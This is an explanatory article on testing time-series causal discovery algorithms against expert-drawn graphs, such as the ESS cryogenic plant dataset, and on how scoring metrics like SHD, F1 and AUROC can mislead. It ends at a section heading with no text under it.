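# Testing causal discovery on time series against expert-built graphs, and what such tests can show about learned world models

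## What does it mean to recover a causal graph from time series?

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable, in which an arrow from A to B means that A acts directly on B. Such a graph can be used to predict how changing one variable would affect the others. People look for causal graphs in recorded data because experiments are often too expensive, too slow or impossible (nobody can switch off El Niño to measure its effect on Canadian weather). Much of this data consists of time series, such as temperatures, prices or brain signals recorded at regular intervals.

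Many algorithms now turn such logs into graphs. Testing one requires a system whose causal graph is already known. Industrial plants are good candidates because engineers built them. In *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system*, Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson (2023) published data from a cryogenic plant together with a graph that its engineers drew. But comparing two graphs is meaningful only if it is clear what an arrow stands for.

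A small invented plant will serve as the example throughout. Liquid flows into a tank, steam heats it, and a controller reads the thermometer and moves the steam valve: more steam when the tank is cold, less when it is hot. The log holds four series:

- D, the disturbance in the inflow (say, how far the incoming liquid departs from its usual temperature)
- T, the temperature in the tank
- V, the position of the valve, where a higher value means more steam
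- Q, the quality of the product

Each of the four variables could act on each of the other three, so there are twelve possible arrows. Four of them are real: D→T, V→T, T→V and T→Q. There is no arrow from D to V because the controller reads only the thermometer, and none from V to Q because steam changes the product only by changing the temperature.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

Behind the graph stands a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one per variable:

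$$X_i = f_i(X_{\mathrm{pa}_i}, \varepsilon_i)$$

Here $X_{\mathrm{pa}_i}$ are the direct causes, or "parents", of $X_i$, and the $\varepsilon_i$ are noise terms, independent of one another. The graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, prefer an assignment sign to the equals sign, which is a little misleading because causation runs in only one direction. A change in T changes Q, but an additive that improves Q does not change T.

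In *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019), a causal arrow X→Y means that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, forcing X to vary makes Y vary, but forcing Y to vary does not change X. An arrow is therefore a prediction about an experiment, even if nobody runs it. Whether a direct arrow is correct also depends on which variables the graph includes. Removing T from the tank's graph, for example, makes V→Q a correct direct arrow.

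An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, this replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. Observing a value and setting it can lead to opposite conclusions. In the tank's log, a wide-open valve goes with a cold tank, because the controller opens the valve when the tank is cold. But if an engineer overrides the controller and forces the valve open, the tank gets hot. Once the engineer sets the valve, we can no longer infer the recent temperature from its position.

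Spirtes and Zhang point out that a causal model is harder to test than an ordinary predictive model, which can be checked against fresh data of the same kind. A causal model predicts how a system behaves when it is manipulated, so new passive observations generally can't validate it, even if it is correct. The field therefore relies heavily on simulations and on systems whose causal graph experts already know.

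### From a process in time to a summary graph

The extension to time series is straightforward. Each series $i$ gets an equation for its value at time $t$:

$$X_t^i = f^i(\text{parents of } X_t^i,\ \varepsilon_t^i)$$

In the version that Mogensen and colleagues use, the parents all lie in the past; other authors also allow effects within a single time step. For the tank the equations are:

$$D_t = f^D(D_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t^D), \qquad T_t = f^T(T_{t-1}, D_{t-1}, V_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t^T)$$

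$$V_t = f^V(T_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t^V), \qquad Q_t = f^Q(T_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t^Q)$$

Temperature depends on its own past because heat stays in the tank, and a cold inflow tends to last for a while. These self-arrows don't count among the twelve. The functions have no time index, which means assuming that the same mechanism operates at every step.

This gives an infinite graph with a node for every series at every time step. *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2012) calls it the full time graph. Nobody can estimate it without further assumptions, because the log holds only one observation of each node. If the pattern of arrows repeats over time and no effect takes longer than some maximum lag, a finite window is enough to describe the whole graph. Most methods then collapse each series into a single node and draw an arrow from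 one series to another if the first influences the second at any lag. This is called the summary graph, or rolled graph.

The collapse discards the lags, so T→V looks the same whether the controller reacts in a second or in an hour. It also discards acyclicity, the absence of loops. In the full time graph, the temperature at step 1 moves the valve at step 2, which changes the temperature at step 3, and no path leads back to its start. In the summary graph, the same process appears as the loop T⇄V. *Case Studies of Causal Discovery from IT Monitoring Time Series* (2023) points out that such loops are legitimate in a summary graph even when the underlying process has none.

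*Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a survey, warns that a summary graph does not always correspond to a structural causal model, and that when it doesn't, it can't support accurate predictions of how interventions would affect the underlying process. For example, if an operator forces the valve open for one step and then returns it to the controller, the four arrows don't determine how hot the tank gets or when.

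### What time order settles

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, so no test of independence can distinguish them. The chain X→Z→Y, the reversed chain X←Z←Y and the fork X←Z→Y are Markov equivalent because in all three, X and Y are dependent, but independent conditional on Z.

Time order helps a great deal in working out the direction of a causal link. An effect can't precede its cause, so if yesterday's temperature and today's valve position are directly linked, the temperature must have affected the valve. Time order doesn't help when cause and effect fall within the same time step. Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026), in *TCD-Arena*, describe recovering these same-step arrows as much like causal discovery from data with no time order.

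Time order also doesn't prevent errors caused by a confounder, a common cause of two variables. Suppose the tank's log leaves out the temperature, T. Both the valve position V and the product quality Q respond to temperature, and temperature persists, so a low reading of Q now helps to predict the valve's next position. An algorithm that relies on prediction will draw Q→V, although quality has no effect on the valve. In a numerical example from Spirtes and Zhang, an unrecorded series drives two recorded ones, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The true effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$ is 0.1, and $X_2$ has no effect on $X_1$. Even with unlimited data, regressing the present on the recorded past gives an estimate of 0.08 for the effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$ and 0.35 for the effect of $X_2$ on $X_1$.

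Slow sampling distorts the graph in a different way. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact rule for how the graph changes. If the log keeps only every $u$-th step, an arrow from A to B appears in the slow graph whenever the true graph contains a route of exactly $u$ arrows from A to B. A double-headed arrow, which marks an unrecorded common cause, also joins two series whenever some series reaches both of them by routes of equal length shorter than $u$.

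In the tank example with $u=2$, the four true arrows remain only because T and D have self-arrows, which create routes of length two such as D→T→T. Three false arrows, D→V, D→Q and V→Q, also appear because indirect effects now look direct, and four pairs get a double-headed arrow. If neither the tank nor the inflow had any memory, all four true arrows would vanish and only the three false ones would remain. Hyttinen and colleagues add that the true graph can't always be recovered from the slow one, even with unlimited data and a known sampling rate, because several different true graphs can produce the same slow graph.

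Their rule assumes that influences along different routes don't cancel exactly. This is a form of faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. It can fail. Spirtes and Zhang take two series with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & 0.5 \\ 0 & -0.8 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.64 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.64 \end{bmatrix}$$

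where the entry 0.5 is the effect of the second series on the first. Sampling every second step replaces $A$ by $A^2$. The second series reaches the first by two routes, with weights $0.8 \times 0.5$ and $0.5 \times (-0.8)$, and the sum is zero. A real and fairly strong arrow has disappeared.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. This seems reasonable for natural systems, but it is less convincing for a plant with a controller, because controllers are designed to cancel disturbances. A good controller moves V to offset the effect of D on T. T then hardly moves, and a test of D and T alone finds almost no dependence between them.

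Averaging hides the order of events. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) uses the result that, in linear processes, averaging enough raw measurements into each logged value makes the logged values behave like independent draws, with lagged effects showing up as simultaneous ones. The paper presents this as useful, because methods for data without time order then apply. It would be a problem for the tank. With hourly averages, temperature and valve affect each other many times within a single logged value, and the standard methods for same-step effects forbid such loops. Coarse clocks and batched logging can also make events look simultaneous when they aren't, according to *seq2cause* (2026), which leaves same-step effects out of its model on the grounds that a single recording can't identify them without extra assumptions.

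### How the algorithms search

The oldest family tests prediction. A series X "Granger-causes" Y, after the economist Clive Granger, if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what the past of all the other series provides. To test D→T in the tank, fit one regression that predicts $T_t$ from the past of all four series and a second one that leaves out D. Then compare the squared errors (RSS, the residual sum of squares) of the two:

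$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{without D}} - \mathrm{RSS}_{\text{full}})/(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{without D}})}{\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{full}}/(N - p_{\text{full}})}$$

where $p$ counts the parameters of each regression and $N$ the data points. A large $F$ means that D earned its place. To read the result causally, one has to assume that the log contains every common cause, that effects take at least one time step, and that the regression model (usually a linear one) is about right. Peters and colleagues show what a same-step effect does to the test: if $X_t$ acts on $Y_t$, each series helps to predict the other, and arrows appear in both directions.

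Adding more series guards against confounders, but it also makes true arrows harder to detect statistically. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a link whose direction is known from climate physics: sea-surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific influence air temperatures over British Columbia, and not the reverse. Over 468 months of data, the two correlate at about 0.3 with a lag of two months, but they also correlate when the Canadian temperatures come first. A Granger-type test gets the direction right, though the effect shrinks to 0.1 and only just reaches significance ($p = 0.037$). When the researchers added an artificial series that the Pacific drives and that has no effect on Canada, the test found the true link in 53% of simulated runs. With six more series, unrelated to the first three,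 the figure fell to 40%.

Their remedy, PCMCI, belongs to the family that tests conditional independence. The parent of this family is the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting everything to everything and deletes a connection as soon as some set of other variables makes the pair independent. PCMCI works in two stages. For each series it begins with the entire recent past as candidate causes and drops whatever shows no association. It then drops whatever becomes independent given the strongest remaining candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on, until a short list $\widehat{\mathcal P}$ is left. The second stage tests each possible arrow from $X^i_{t-\tau}$ to $X^j_t$ by asking whether

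$$X^i_{t-\tau} \perp\!\!\!\perp X^j_t \;\big|\; \widehat{\mathcal P}(X^j_t)\setminus\{X^i_{t-\tau}\},\ \widehat{\mathcal P}(X^i_{t-\tau})$$

holds, that is, whether the two are independent once the likely causes of both are given. Conditioning on the causes of the effect removes indirect links and recorded common causes. Conditioning on the causes of the cause deals with series that change slowly and so resemble their own past, which otherwise produce false alarms. On the Pacific example, with all seven extra series included, PCMCI found the link more than 80% of the time.

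PCMCI can use different independence tests, so it can handle nonlinear effects. Like its whole family, it assumes faithfulness. It also assumes the causal Markov condition, which holds that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of the rest of the past. Every common cause must be in the log, and the method covers only lagged effects. An extension, PCMCI+, adds same-step arrows, but as *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (2022) notes, it still assumes no unrecorded common causes. FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm, drops that assumption, and tsFCI adapts FCI to time series. Their results are less definite, because for some connections they can't determine whether there is an arrow or a confounder. Runge and colleagues trust the arrows that PCMCI leaves out more than those it draws, because the absence of a link rests on weaker assumptions.

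Score-based methods don't test arrows one at a time. They give each whole graph a score for how well it fits the data, and search for the best. DYNOTEARS, by Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, writes the data as

$$\mathbf X = \mathbf X \mathbf W + \mathbf Y \mathbf A + \mathbf Z$$

where $\mathbf X$ holds the current values, $\mathbf Y$ the lagged ones and $\mathbf Z$ the noise, while $\mathbf W$ and $\mathbf A$ contain the strengths of the same-step and the lagged arrows. It minimises

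$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf X\mathbf W-\mathbf Y\mathbf A\rVert_F^2+\lambda_W\lVert \mathbf W\rVert_1+\lambda_A\lVert \mathbf A\rVert_1$$

on condition that $\mathbf W$ contains no loops. The first term is the ordinary squared prediction error. The other two charge a fee for every bit of arrow strength, which drives weak arrows to zero, and a cutoff at the end removes the stragglers.

The difficult part is ruling out loops, because the number of loop-free graphs is enormous. DYNOTEARS uses a function from earlier work, $h(\mathbf W) = \operatorname{tr} e^{\mathbf W \circ \mathbf W} - d$, where $d$ is the number of series. The function equals zero exactly when the graph has no loops, because it adds up the weights of all routes that return to their starting point, and the weights are squared so they can't cancel. This turns the search through graphs into a smooth optimisation problem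 that standard software can handle.

DYNOTEARS assumes linear effects, a graph that stays the same over time, and noise that is independent between series, which rules out unrecorded common causes. For the same-step arrows, it also requires the noise to be either non-Gaussian (not following the bell curve) or Gaussian with a variance of one in every series. The Gaussian option is odd for a real plant because it depends on the units. Recording a tank's temperature in thousandths of a degree instead of degrees multiplies the variance of its noise by a million without changing the physics.

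The fourth family uses non-Gaussian noise to infer causal direction. Suppose X and some noise $\varepsilon$ are both spread evenly between −1 and 1, and $Y = X + \varepsilon$. If we predict Y from X, the error is $\varepsilon$, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the error depends on Y. When Y is at its maximum of 2, X must be 1 and the error is zero, but when Y is 0, X could be anywhere between −1 and 1. This dependence shows that the second direction is wrong. With Gaussian variables, the error is independent of the predictor in both directions, so this test can't distinguish them.

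*Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity* (Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) built this idea into a method called VAR-LiNGAM. It uses the same kind of linear equation as DYNOTEARS. It first fits an ordinary regression of the present on the past, then uses the asymmetry to find same-step arrows in the residuals, and finally corrects the lagged effects to account for those arrows. Ignoring same-step effects can change the lagged coefficients drastically. The method assumes linear effects, no same-step loops, no unrecorded variables, and independent noise that is clearly non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues expect the method to fail completely if the noise is close to Gaussian. An analyst can check whether the residuals look non-Gaussian, but nonlinear effects may also make them look that way.

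What worries me less about these assumptions than their number is how quietly they fail.

 

In one simulation by Peters and colleagues, an unrecorded series affected X after one time step and Y after two. Granger's test and the time-series version of LiNGAM both wrongly reported X→Y, with no sign of a problem in their output. The researchers' own method, TiMINo, returns "I do not know" when its residuals fail an independence check, and it did so here. The check failed, however, when the hidden series did not depend on its own past and the noise was Gaussian.

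### World models

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents how its environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. In some systems it is a separate component that engineers train to predict the next state from the current state and an action. In others it was not designed, and if there is one, it is somewhere in the weights of a large network. Before letting such a system run the tank, it makes sense to check whether its world model contains the arrow V→T with the right sign. In the log, an open valve accompanies a cold tank. A model that learned only this association might predict the log fairly well, but a system that relied on it to warm the tank would close the valve. More data from the same log may not expose the mistake, because the valve rarely moved for any reason other than the temperature.

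## How do experts build the answer key for a real plant?

The graph of the invented tank is correct by definition because its arrows come straight from the tank's equations. A working plant has no such equations, so people who know the equipment have to draw its causal graph. This expert graph then serves as the benchmark's answer key. Mogensen and colleagues explain most of the choices behind their graph, which makes the cryogenic plant a good example of how an answer key is built.

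### The plant and its log

The plant belongs to the European Spallation Source in Lund, Sweden, a research facility that was still under construction when the dataset came out. Its accelerator will fire protons at a target to knock loose neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. Parts of the accelerator have to run close to absolute zero, so the plant cools helium to 4.5 kelvin and sends it to a liquid helium bath that cools the accelerator's cavities. The helium then returns to be cooled again, so the plant forms one large loop, with several smaller loops inside it. An algorithm that can only produce summary graphs without loops can't recover the correct graph for this plant.

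Sensors record 233 process variables, such as temperatures, pressures and flows. The variables belong to 35 subsystems, most of which are pieces of equipment like a turbine or a compressor. The high-pressure compressor has 22 sensors, while the system that supports all six turbines has one. The published dataset, the European Spallation Source's *Causal Learning at ESS* (2024), is a 5.5 GB archive of readings from three periods of steady operation around New Year 2023, lasting 63, 86 and 62 hours.

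A typical sensor reports about 14 times a second, but the sensors don't share a clock, and the gaps between one sensor's readings vary too. Most time-series methods assume a complete row of values for every time step, which the raw log doesn't have. *Causal discovery with ESS data*, the online guide to the dataset, links to code that builds these rows. The code cuts time into equal intervals and averages each sensor's readings within each interval. If a sensor has no reading in an interval, the code repeats that sensor's last value.

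Averaging can hide the order of events. According to the guide, significant changes in many variables are much slower than the sampling, so short intervals should do little harm. But Mogensen and colleagues also leave time lags out of their causal graph because, they say, the system develops "very fast". Perhaps both are true, if pressure changes cross the plant almost at once while temperatures drift for hours. An analyst still has to pick an interval, and it isn't obvious which description should guide the choice.

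The researchers did not clean the readings before releasing them, because they consider cleaning part of the task. Some sensors may freeze at one value, jump suddenly or give physically impossible values.

Operators run the plant by choosing set points, the values they want it to hold. The researchers picked the three periods so that the set points stay constant within each period and differ between periods. Changing the set points works somewhat like an intervention and can help find the direction of an arrow. If the tank's operators raise the target temperature, the controller's equation changes, but temperature affects quality as before. A regression that predicts Q from T therefore still holds after the change, while one that predicts T from Q generally doesn't. The dataset doesn't include the set points themselves, so an analyst knows that something changed between the periods but not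 what.

### From pipes to arrows

Engineers who had worked extensively with the plant drew the graph from their knowledge of it. They first had to decide what each node would represent. One node for each of the 233 sensors would give 54,056 possible arrows (233 × 232), too many for anyone to judge, so they chose subsystems, which are few enough to think about and correspond to real equipment.

An arrow between two subsystems marks a direct causal link. Most arrows follow a physical connection, such as a pipe that carries helium from one subsystem to the other. But the pipes alone don't determine the graph, because effects can also travel against the flow. Closing a valve, for example, can raise the pressure upstream. The graph also includes subsystems that don't appear in the plant's flow diagram, such as the one that supports the three cold compressors.

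A system expert then labelled every arrow weak or strong, based on a qualitative understanding of how much the first subsystem influences the second. Nobody measured these strengths. Some weak arrows may represent effects that occur only under certain conditions, and 211 hours of steady running may not include those conditions. An algorithm that misses such an arrow is marked wrong even if the log contains no evidence of the effect.

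Twelve of the 35 subsystems have no node of their own:

| Subsystems without a node | Number | Sensors | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat exchangers | 6 | 23 | The engineers split them between the turbine subsystems |
| Measuring points at the warm end of the plant | 4 | 12 | They lie along connections between other subsystems |
| Dewar (a vessel for cold liquid) | 1 | 9 | The engineers merged it into turbine 6 |
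| General turbine support | 1 | 1 | It has only a weak link to the turbines in stable operation |

That leaves 23 nodes, which matches the count that *Causal discovery with ESS data* gives for the released graph.

An algorithm given all 233 series can miss correct arrows because the series include the warm-end measuring points. One of these points lies on the connection from the third cold compressor (C3) to the sub-atmospheric compressor (SP), and its readings may capture much of what passes between the two. If the algorithm conditions on those readings, C3 and SP can look independent, and the algorithm then drops the correct arrow C3→SP. The tank had the same problem, since V→Q is a correct direct arrow only if the graph leaves out T.

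The experts left out the turbine support system for a different reason. It interacts with all six turbines, but they expected little sign of this in stable operation. So the key omits some real influences because the data would hardly reveal them, although it includes other weak ones.

Ziletti (2026) made a similar choice in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, which uses simulated plants whose true graphs are known exactly. Each plant has a disturbance that a controller can cancel, like D in the tank. The disturbance still counts as a cause of the product's quality, but the data may show no dependence between them, so Ziletti removes it from the candidate causes whenever the controller is on. This seems fair to the algorithms, but it means that an answer key can depend on what its makers expect to be detectable in the data, as well as on how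 the plant works.

Two of the 23 nodes, the helium supply to the accelerator and the thermal shield, have incomplete measurements. For the thermal shield, the log covers only the helium going in and coming out. Either node could therefore contain an unrecorded common cause. The experts considered any such confounding negligible because the helium circulates in a largely self-contained system and these two nodes have few connections to the rest. This argument is plausible, but it comes from the same people who drew the graph, and passive data can't easily confirm it.

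The finished graph is a table with 23 rows and 23 columns, in which 0 means no arrow, 1 a weak arrow and 2 a strong one. Columns are causes and rows are effects. The 2023 preprint by Mogensen and colleagues defines rows as causes and columns as effects, so anyone who scores an algorithm by that definition will mark correct arrows as reversed. Every entry on the diagonal is 2 by convention. Scoring should exclude these 23 entries, because we already know that a subsystem depends on its own past.

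### From sensors back to subsystems

An ordinary causal discovery algorithm run on the log returns arrows between sensors, but the answer key has arrows between subsystems. Someone has to convert the sensor arrows into subsystem arrows before scoring, and Mogensen and colleagues don't prescribe a method for this.

The obvious rule is to draw an arrow from A to B if the algorithm finds one from any sensor in A to any sensor in B. This produces false arrows between large subsystems. Suppose that every test of a non-existent effect has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the other tests. Take two unconnected subsystems with 22 and 17 sensors, the sizes of the two largest in the plant. There are 374 sensor pairs in each direction, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

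$$1 - 0.99^{374} \approx 0.98$$

For subsystems with five and three sensors, like the first turbine and the first adsorber (a filter for impurities), the chance of a false alarm is only 14%. These figures are rough because real tests on neighbouring sensors aren't independent. Still, the algorithm's errors would partly depend on how many sensors the manufacturer installed in each subsystem. A stricter rule, such as requiring several sensor-level arrows, reduces false alarms but misses more real effects.

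Another option is to combine the sensors first, for example by putting all the series in a subsystem on a common scale and averaging them. But if one reading rises whenever another falls, their average hardly moves, and the subsystem appears inactive. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) warns that without data from interventions, it is hard to test whether such averages can validly replace the original variables. The paper compares common shortcuts with an approach that keeps all the series in a group and tests whole groups against each other. This avoids the cancellation, but the tests become much more demanding with up to 22 series in a group.

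Two teams could therefore run the same algorithm on the same log and get different scores if they cleaned the data differently, chose different time intervals or converted the arrows by different rules.

### The case for engineered systems

Mogensen and colleagues object that simulated data can contain artefacts of the simulation, which algorithms may exploit instead of finding causes. Simulating a plant would still be much easier than using a real one, because the graph could be read off the program. Real data avoid the artefacts, but usually nobody knows the true graph. Engineered systems are a compromise because the people who built them know at least part of the causal structure.

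This argument is most convincing for whether a connection exists, since a pipe is either there or it isn't. It is less convincing for how strong an effect is, or whether it deserves an arrow, because an engineer can know how a machine fits together without knowing how much a small pressure change in one compressor matters three components away.

The researchers also point out that interventions in engineered systems are common, well defined and feasible, because operators change the inputs. This may be the biggest advantage of such systems, but the cryoplant dataset makes little use of it. The dataset covers steady operation under three unknown sets of inputs, but not the moments when an operator changed the inputs.

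Mogensen and colleagues write that nobody can ensure their answer key is correct, because it comes from background knowledge. Other people might divide the plant into different subsystems, and a system this complex may have several graphs that are equally right in some sense. The researchers therefore caution against reading much into small differences between algorithms' scores. They see the benchmark mainly as a chance to try out methods on complex real data "in which the gist of the causal structure is known".

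The experts' graph is probably right in its main features, because the plant's design has been in use for more than 20 years, the documentation is good, and many connections are obvious from the layout. If an algorithm misses nearly all the strong arrows, the fault is probably in the algorithm, provided the conversion from sensors to subsystems was reasonable. But if one algorithm beats another by two arrows, that is very weak evidence that it is better, because two competent engineers could easily disagree about two arrows.

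The paper reports correlations among 38 sensors. They are high between an adsorber and two turbines, as the graph would suggest, though the researchers add that such correlations can be spurious. The paper also reports Granger tests between pairs drawn from 16 subsystems, using one hour of data averaged over each second, but it doesn't score any algorithm.

Each test uses the past of only the two subsystems in the pair, so it can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. A plant that circulates the same helium in a loop should have many indirect effects. The researchers conclude that this simple approach recovers "some of the structure", but they don't count how many arrows it gets right or wrong.

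As of late 2026, no later study appears to have published algorithm scores on the cryoplant data. Ziletti lists the dataset among existing benchmarks but tests algorithms on simulated plants. *Enabling Joint Benchmarking of Automated Root Cause Analysis and Causal Discovery* (Mehling, Pieper and colleagues, 2026) also lists it but uses data from a lathe. The work needed to prepare the cryoplant data may be part of the reason.

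### Other plants, other keys

Few plants release their data, as Ziletti notes, so there aren't many alternatives. The lathe benchmark, causRCA, is named after root cause analysis, the search for the origin of a fault. Its graph has 92 nodes and 104 arrows. Each node is a single variable or alarm, so there is no need to convert sensors to subsystems. The data include 170 recordings of normal operation and another 100 of faults with known causes, which the team created by connecting a simulated lathe to a real industrial controller and forcing sensor readings.

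Mehling and colleagues describe the graph as expert-validated but say little about how it was drawn, so it is hard to judge why an arrow is missing. The coolant subsystem, for example, has fifteen nodes and only ten arrows, so on its own it splits into at least five disconnected pieces. Perhaps most of its parts really don't affect one another. But if the experts drew only the links they felt sure of, some of the arrows counted as an algorithm's mistakes would be real. Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026), in *MATERO-RCA*, take the graph as given and use it to trace faults, so any mistake in it would affect their results too.

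The older *CIPCaD-Bench* (Menegozzo, Dall'Alba and Fiorini, 2022) bases its key on the layout of the production process. It includes two datasets, one of which comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used as a test problem since the early 1990s. The key for this dataset is a human judgement about the plant, even though the simulator's equations are available and might have given an exact graph. The researchers followed an earlier paper's account of the plant's mechanical relationships and ordered the variables within each unit by their position in the production process. This gave 32 arrows for 33 variables.

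Later work tends to drop that qualification. *DMCD* (2026) refers to a Tennessee Eastman graph derived from the plant's description as the "true causal structure", and *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) ranks algorithms by how closely their results match the "ground truth" for the CIPCaD-Bench data.

The second dataset comes from a working food factory, with 17 variables recorded every five minutes over about 80 days. Material passes from machine to machine in a known order, which determines the direction of the arrows between machines. The researchers also give delays, such as 160 to 240 minutes for a change in one early variable to reach the final quality measure. They couldn't establish which variable acts on which within a single machine, so they published two answer keys, one with 83 arrows that leaves out links within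 machines, and one with 108 that connects all the variables of the same machine.

Menegozzo and colleagues ran ten algorithms on the same log from the same factory. The average true positive rate (the share of real arrows that an algorithm finds) was 0.20 with the smaller key and 0.53 with the larger one. They attribute the difference to the number of arrows in the key, but that can't explain all of it. With the smaller key, the algorithms found about 17 of 83 arrows on average. Even if every algorithm also found all 25 arrows that the larger key adds, the average would be only 42 out of 108, or 0.39 (assuming that the larger key contains the smaller one). The rest of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts reversed arrows separately from missed ones.

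Göbler, Windisch and Drton (2023) built causalAssembly from measurements of an assembly line. They worked out part of the graph from the physics of the production steps and estimated the rest by regression. They then fitted statistical models to the measurements and used them to generate new data that follow the finished graph exactly. The key is therefore correct for the generated data, even if the engineers were wrong about the assembly line. The generated data also have no unrecorded common causes and keep the company's measurements private, but they lack some of the features that make a real log difficult for algorithms.

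*Case Studies of Causal Discovery from IT Monitoring Time Series* applies methods such as PCMCI+ and DYNOTEARS to monitoring data from IT systems. These systems are also engineered, so an expert drawing a graph can start from which component sends data to which, much as the cryoplant's engineers could start from the pipes. But a surge of users can slow down many components at once, so confounding is harder to dismiss than in a closed helium circuit.

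Some benchmarks rely less on engineers' judgement. CausalRivers builds its graphs from metadata about river networks. Causal chambers are physical devices with inputs that researchers can control, so researchers can check an arrow in the graph by experiment.

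## How is a recovered graph scored, and what does the number mean?

Once an algorithm's graph and the experts' graph have the same nodes, researchers compare them mostly by counting arrows, and they usually report one or two numbers from that count. Whether a number is good depends on how many arrows the true graph and the algorithm's graph each have.

### Counting arrows

Suppose an algorithm run on the log of the invented tank returns three arrows: D→V, T→V and T→Q. The real arrows are D→T, V→T, T→V and T→Q. The algorithm therefore has two hits (true positives, TP), one false arrow (a false positive, FP) and two misses (false negatives, FN). This gives

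$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{2}{3},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{1}{2},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=\frac{4}{7}$$

Precision is the share of returned arrows that are real, and recall is the share of real arrows that the algorithm returned. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrow additions, removals and reversals needed to turn one graph into the other, so lower is better. Here it is 3, from removing D→V and adding D→T and V→T.

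| Graph | Hits | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 4 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Three random arrows (on average) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 5 |
| All twelve arrows | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 8 |

The table counts each wrong or missing directed arrow once, so a reversed arrow would add two points, one for the false arrow and one for the missing one. Wahl and Runge (2024), in *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs*, instead add one point for each pair of nodes where the two graphs differ in any way. By that rule the algorithm still scores 3, but the empty graph's score also drops to 3, because missing both arrows between T and V adds only one point. *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026) scores links and directions separately,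 so a reversed arrow is a true positive for the link but both a false positive and a false negative for the direction.

By SHD, the empty graph beats three random arrows. Adding an arrow lowers the SHD by one if the arrow is real and raises it by one if it isn't, so a guess lowers the expected SHD only if it is more likely right than wrong. In the tank, one possible arrow in three is real. In most plants, the share is much smaller. The lathe benchmark causRCA has 104 arrows out of 8,372 possible ones (92 × 91), so the empty graph has an SHD of 104. An algorithm that returned 100 arrows and got 40 right would do far better than chance, since 100 random arrows would include about one real arrow. Its SHD would still be 124 (60 wrong arrows plus 64 missed ones), which is worse than the empty graph's 104.

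*Sample, estimate, aggregate* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on simulated graphs with 100 variables and about 400 arrows. One method, a neural network called AVICI, had SHDs between 382 and 402, while an empty graph would have an SHD of about 400.

F1 has the opposite weakness. Drawing all twelve possible arrows in the tank requires no data and earns an F1 of 0.50, not far below the algorithm's 0.57.

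### Thresholds and rankings

Many algorithms give every possible arrow a confidence, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which an arrow counts as returned. Suppose the tank algorithm's confidences were:

| Arrow | Confidence | Real? |
|---|---|---|
| T→Q | 0.9 | yes |
| T→V | 0.8 | yes |
| D→V | 0.6 | no |
| D→T | 0.4 | yes |
| V→Q | 0.3 | no |
| V→T | 0.2 | yes |
| The other six | below 0.1 | no |

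A cutoff of 0.5 gives the graph scored above. With a cutoff of 0.35, F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.75, and with 0.15 it reaches 0.80. An analyst who tries several cutoffs and reports the best score is using the reference graph to choose the cutoff, which nobody applying the algorithm to a new plant can do. Wu and colleagues use the cutoff that each method's developers published, or 0.5 if there is none, a rule that at least doesn't depend on the reference graph.

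AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The tank has 4 real arrows and 8 false ones, which make 32 real-false pairs. The ranking puts the real arrow higher in 29 of them, so the AUROC is 29/32, or about 0.91.

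That sounds much better than an F1 of 0.57, though both scores describe the same algorithm. On a sparse graph, AUROC can make a poor ranking look good. For the lathe, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that an average real arrow ranks below 5% of the 8,268 false ones, or more than 400, so the top hundred arrows could be mostly wrong. Average precision is stricter here. It is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each real arrow (0.85 for the tank). A random ranking scores roughly the share of possible arrows that are real, which is about 0.01 for the lathe.

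### What guessing would score

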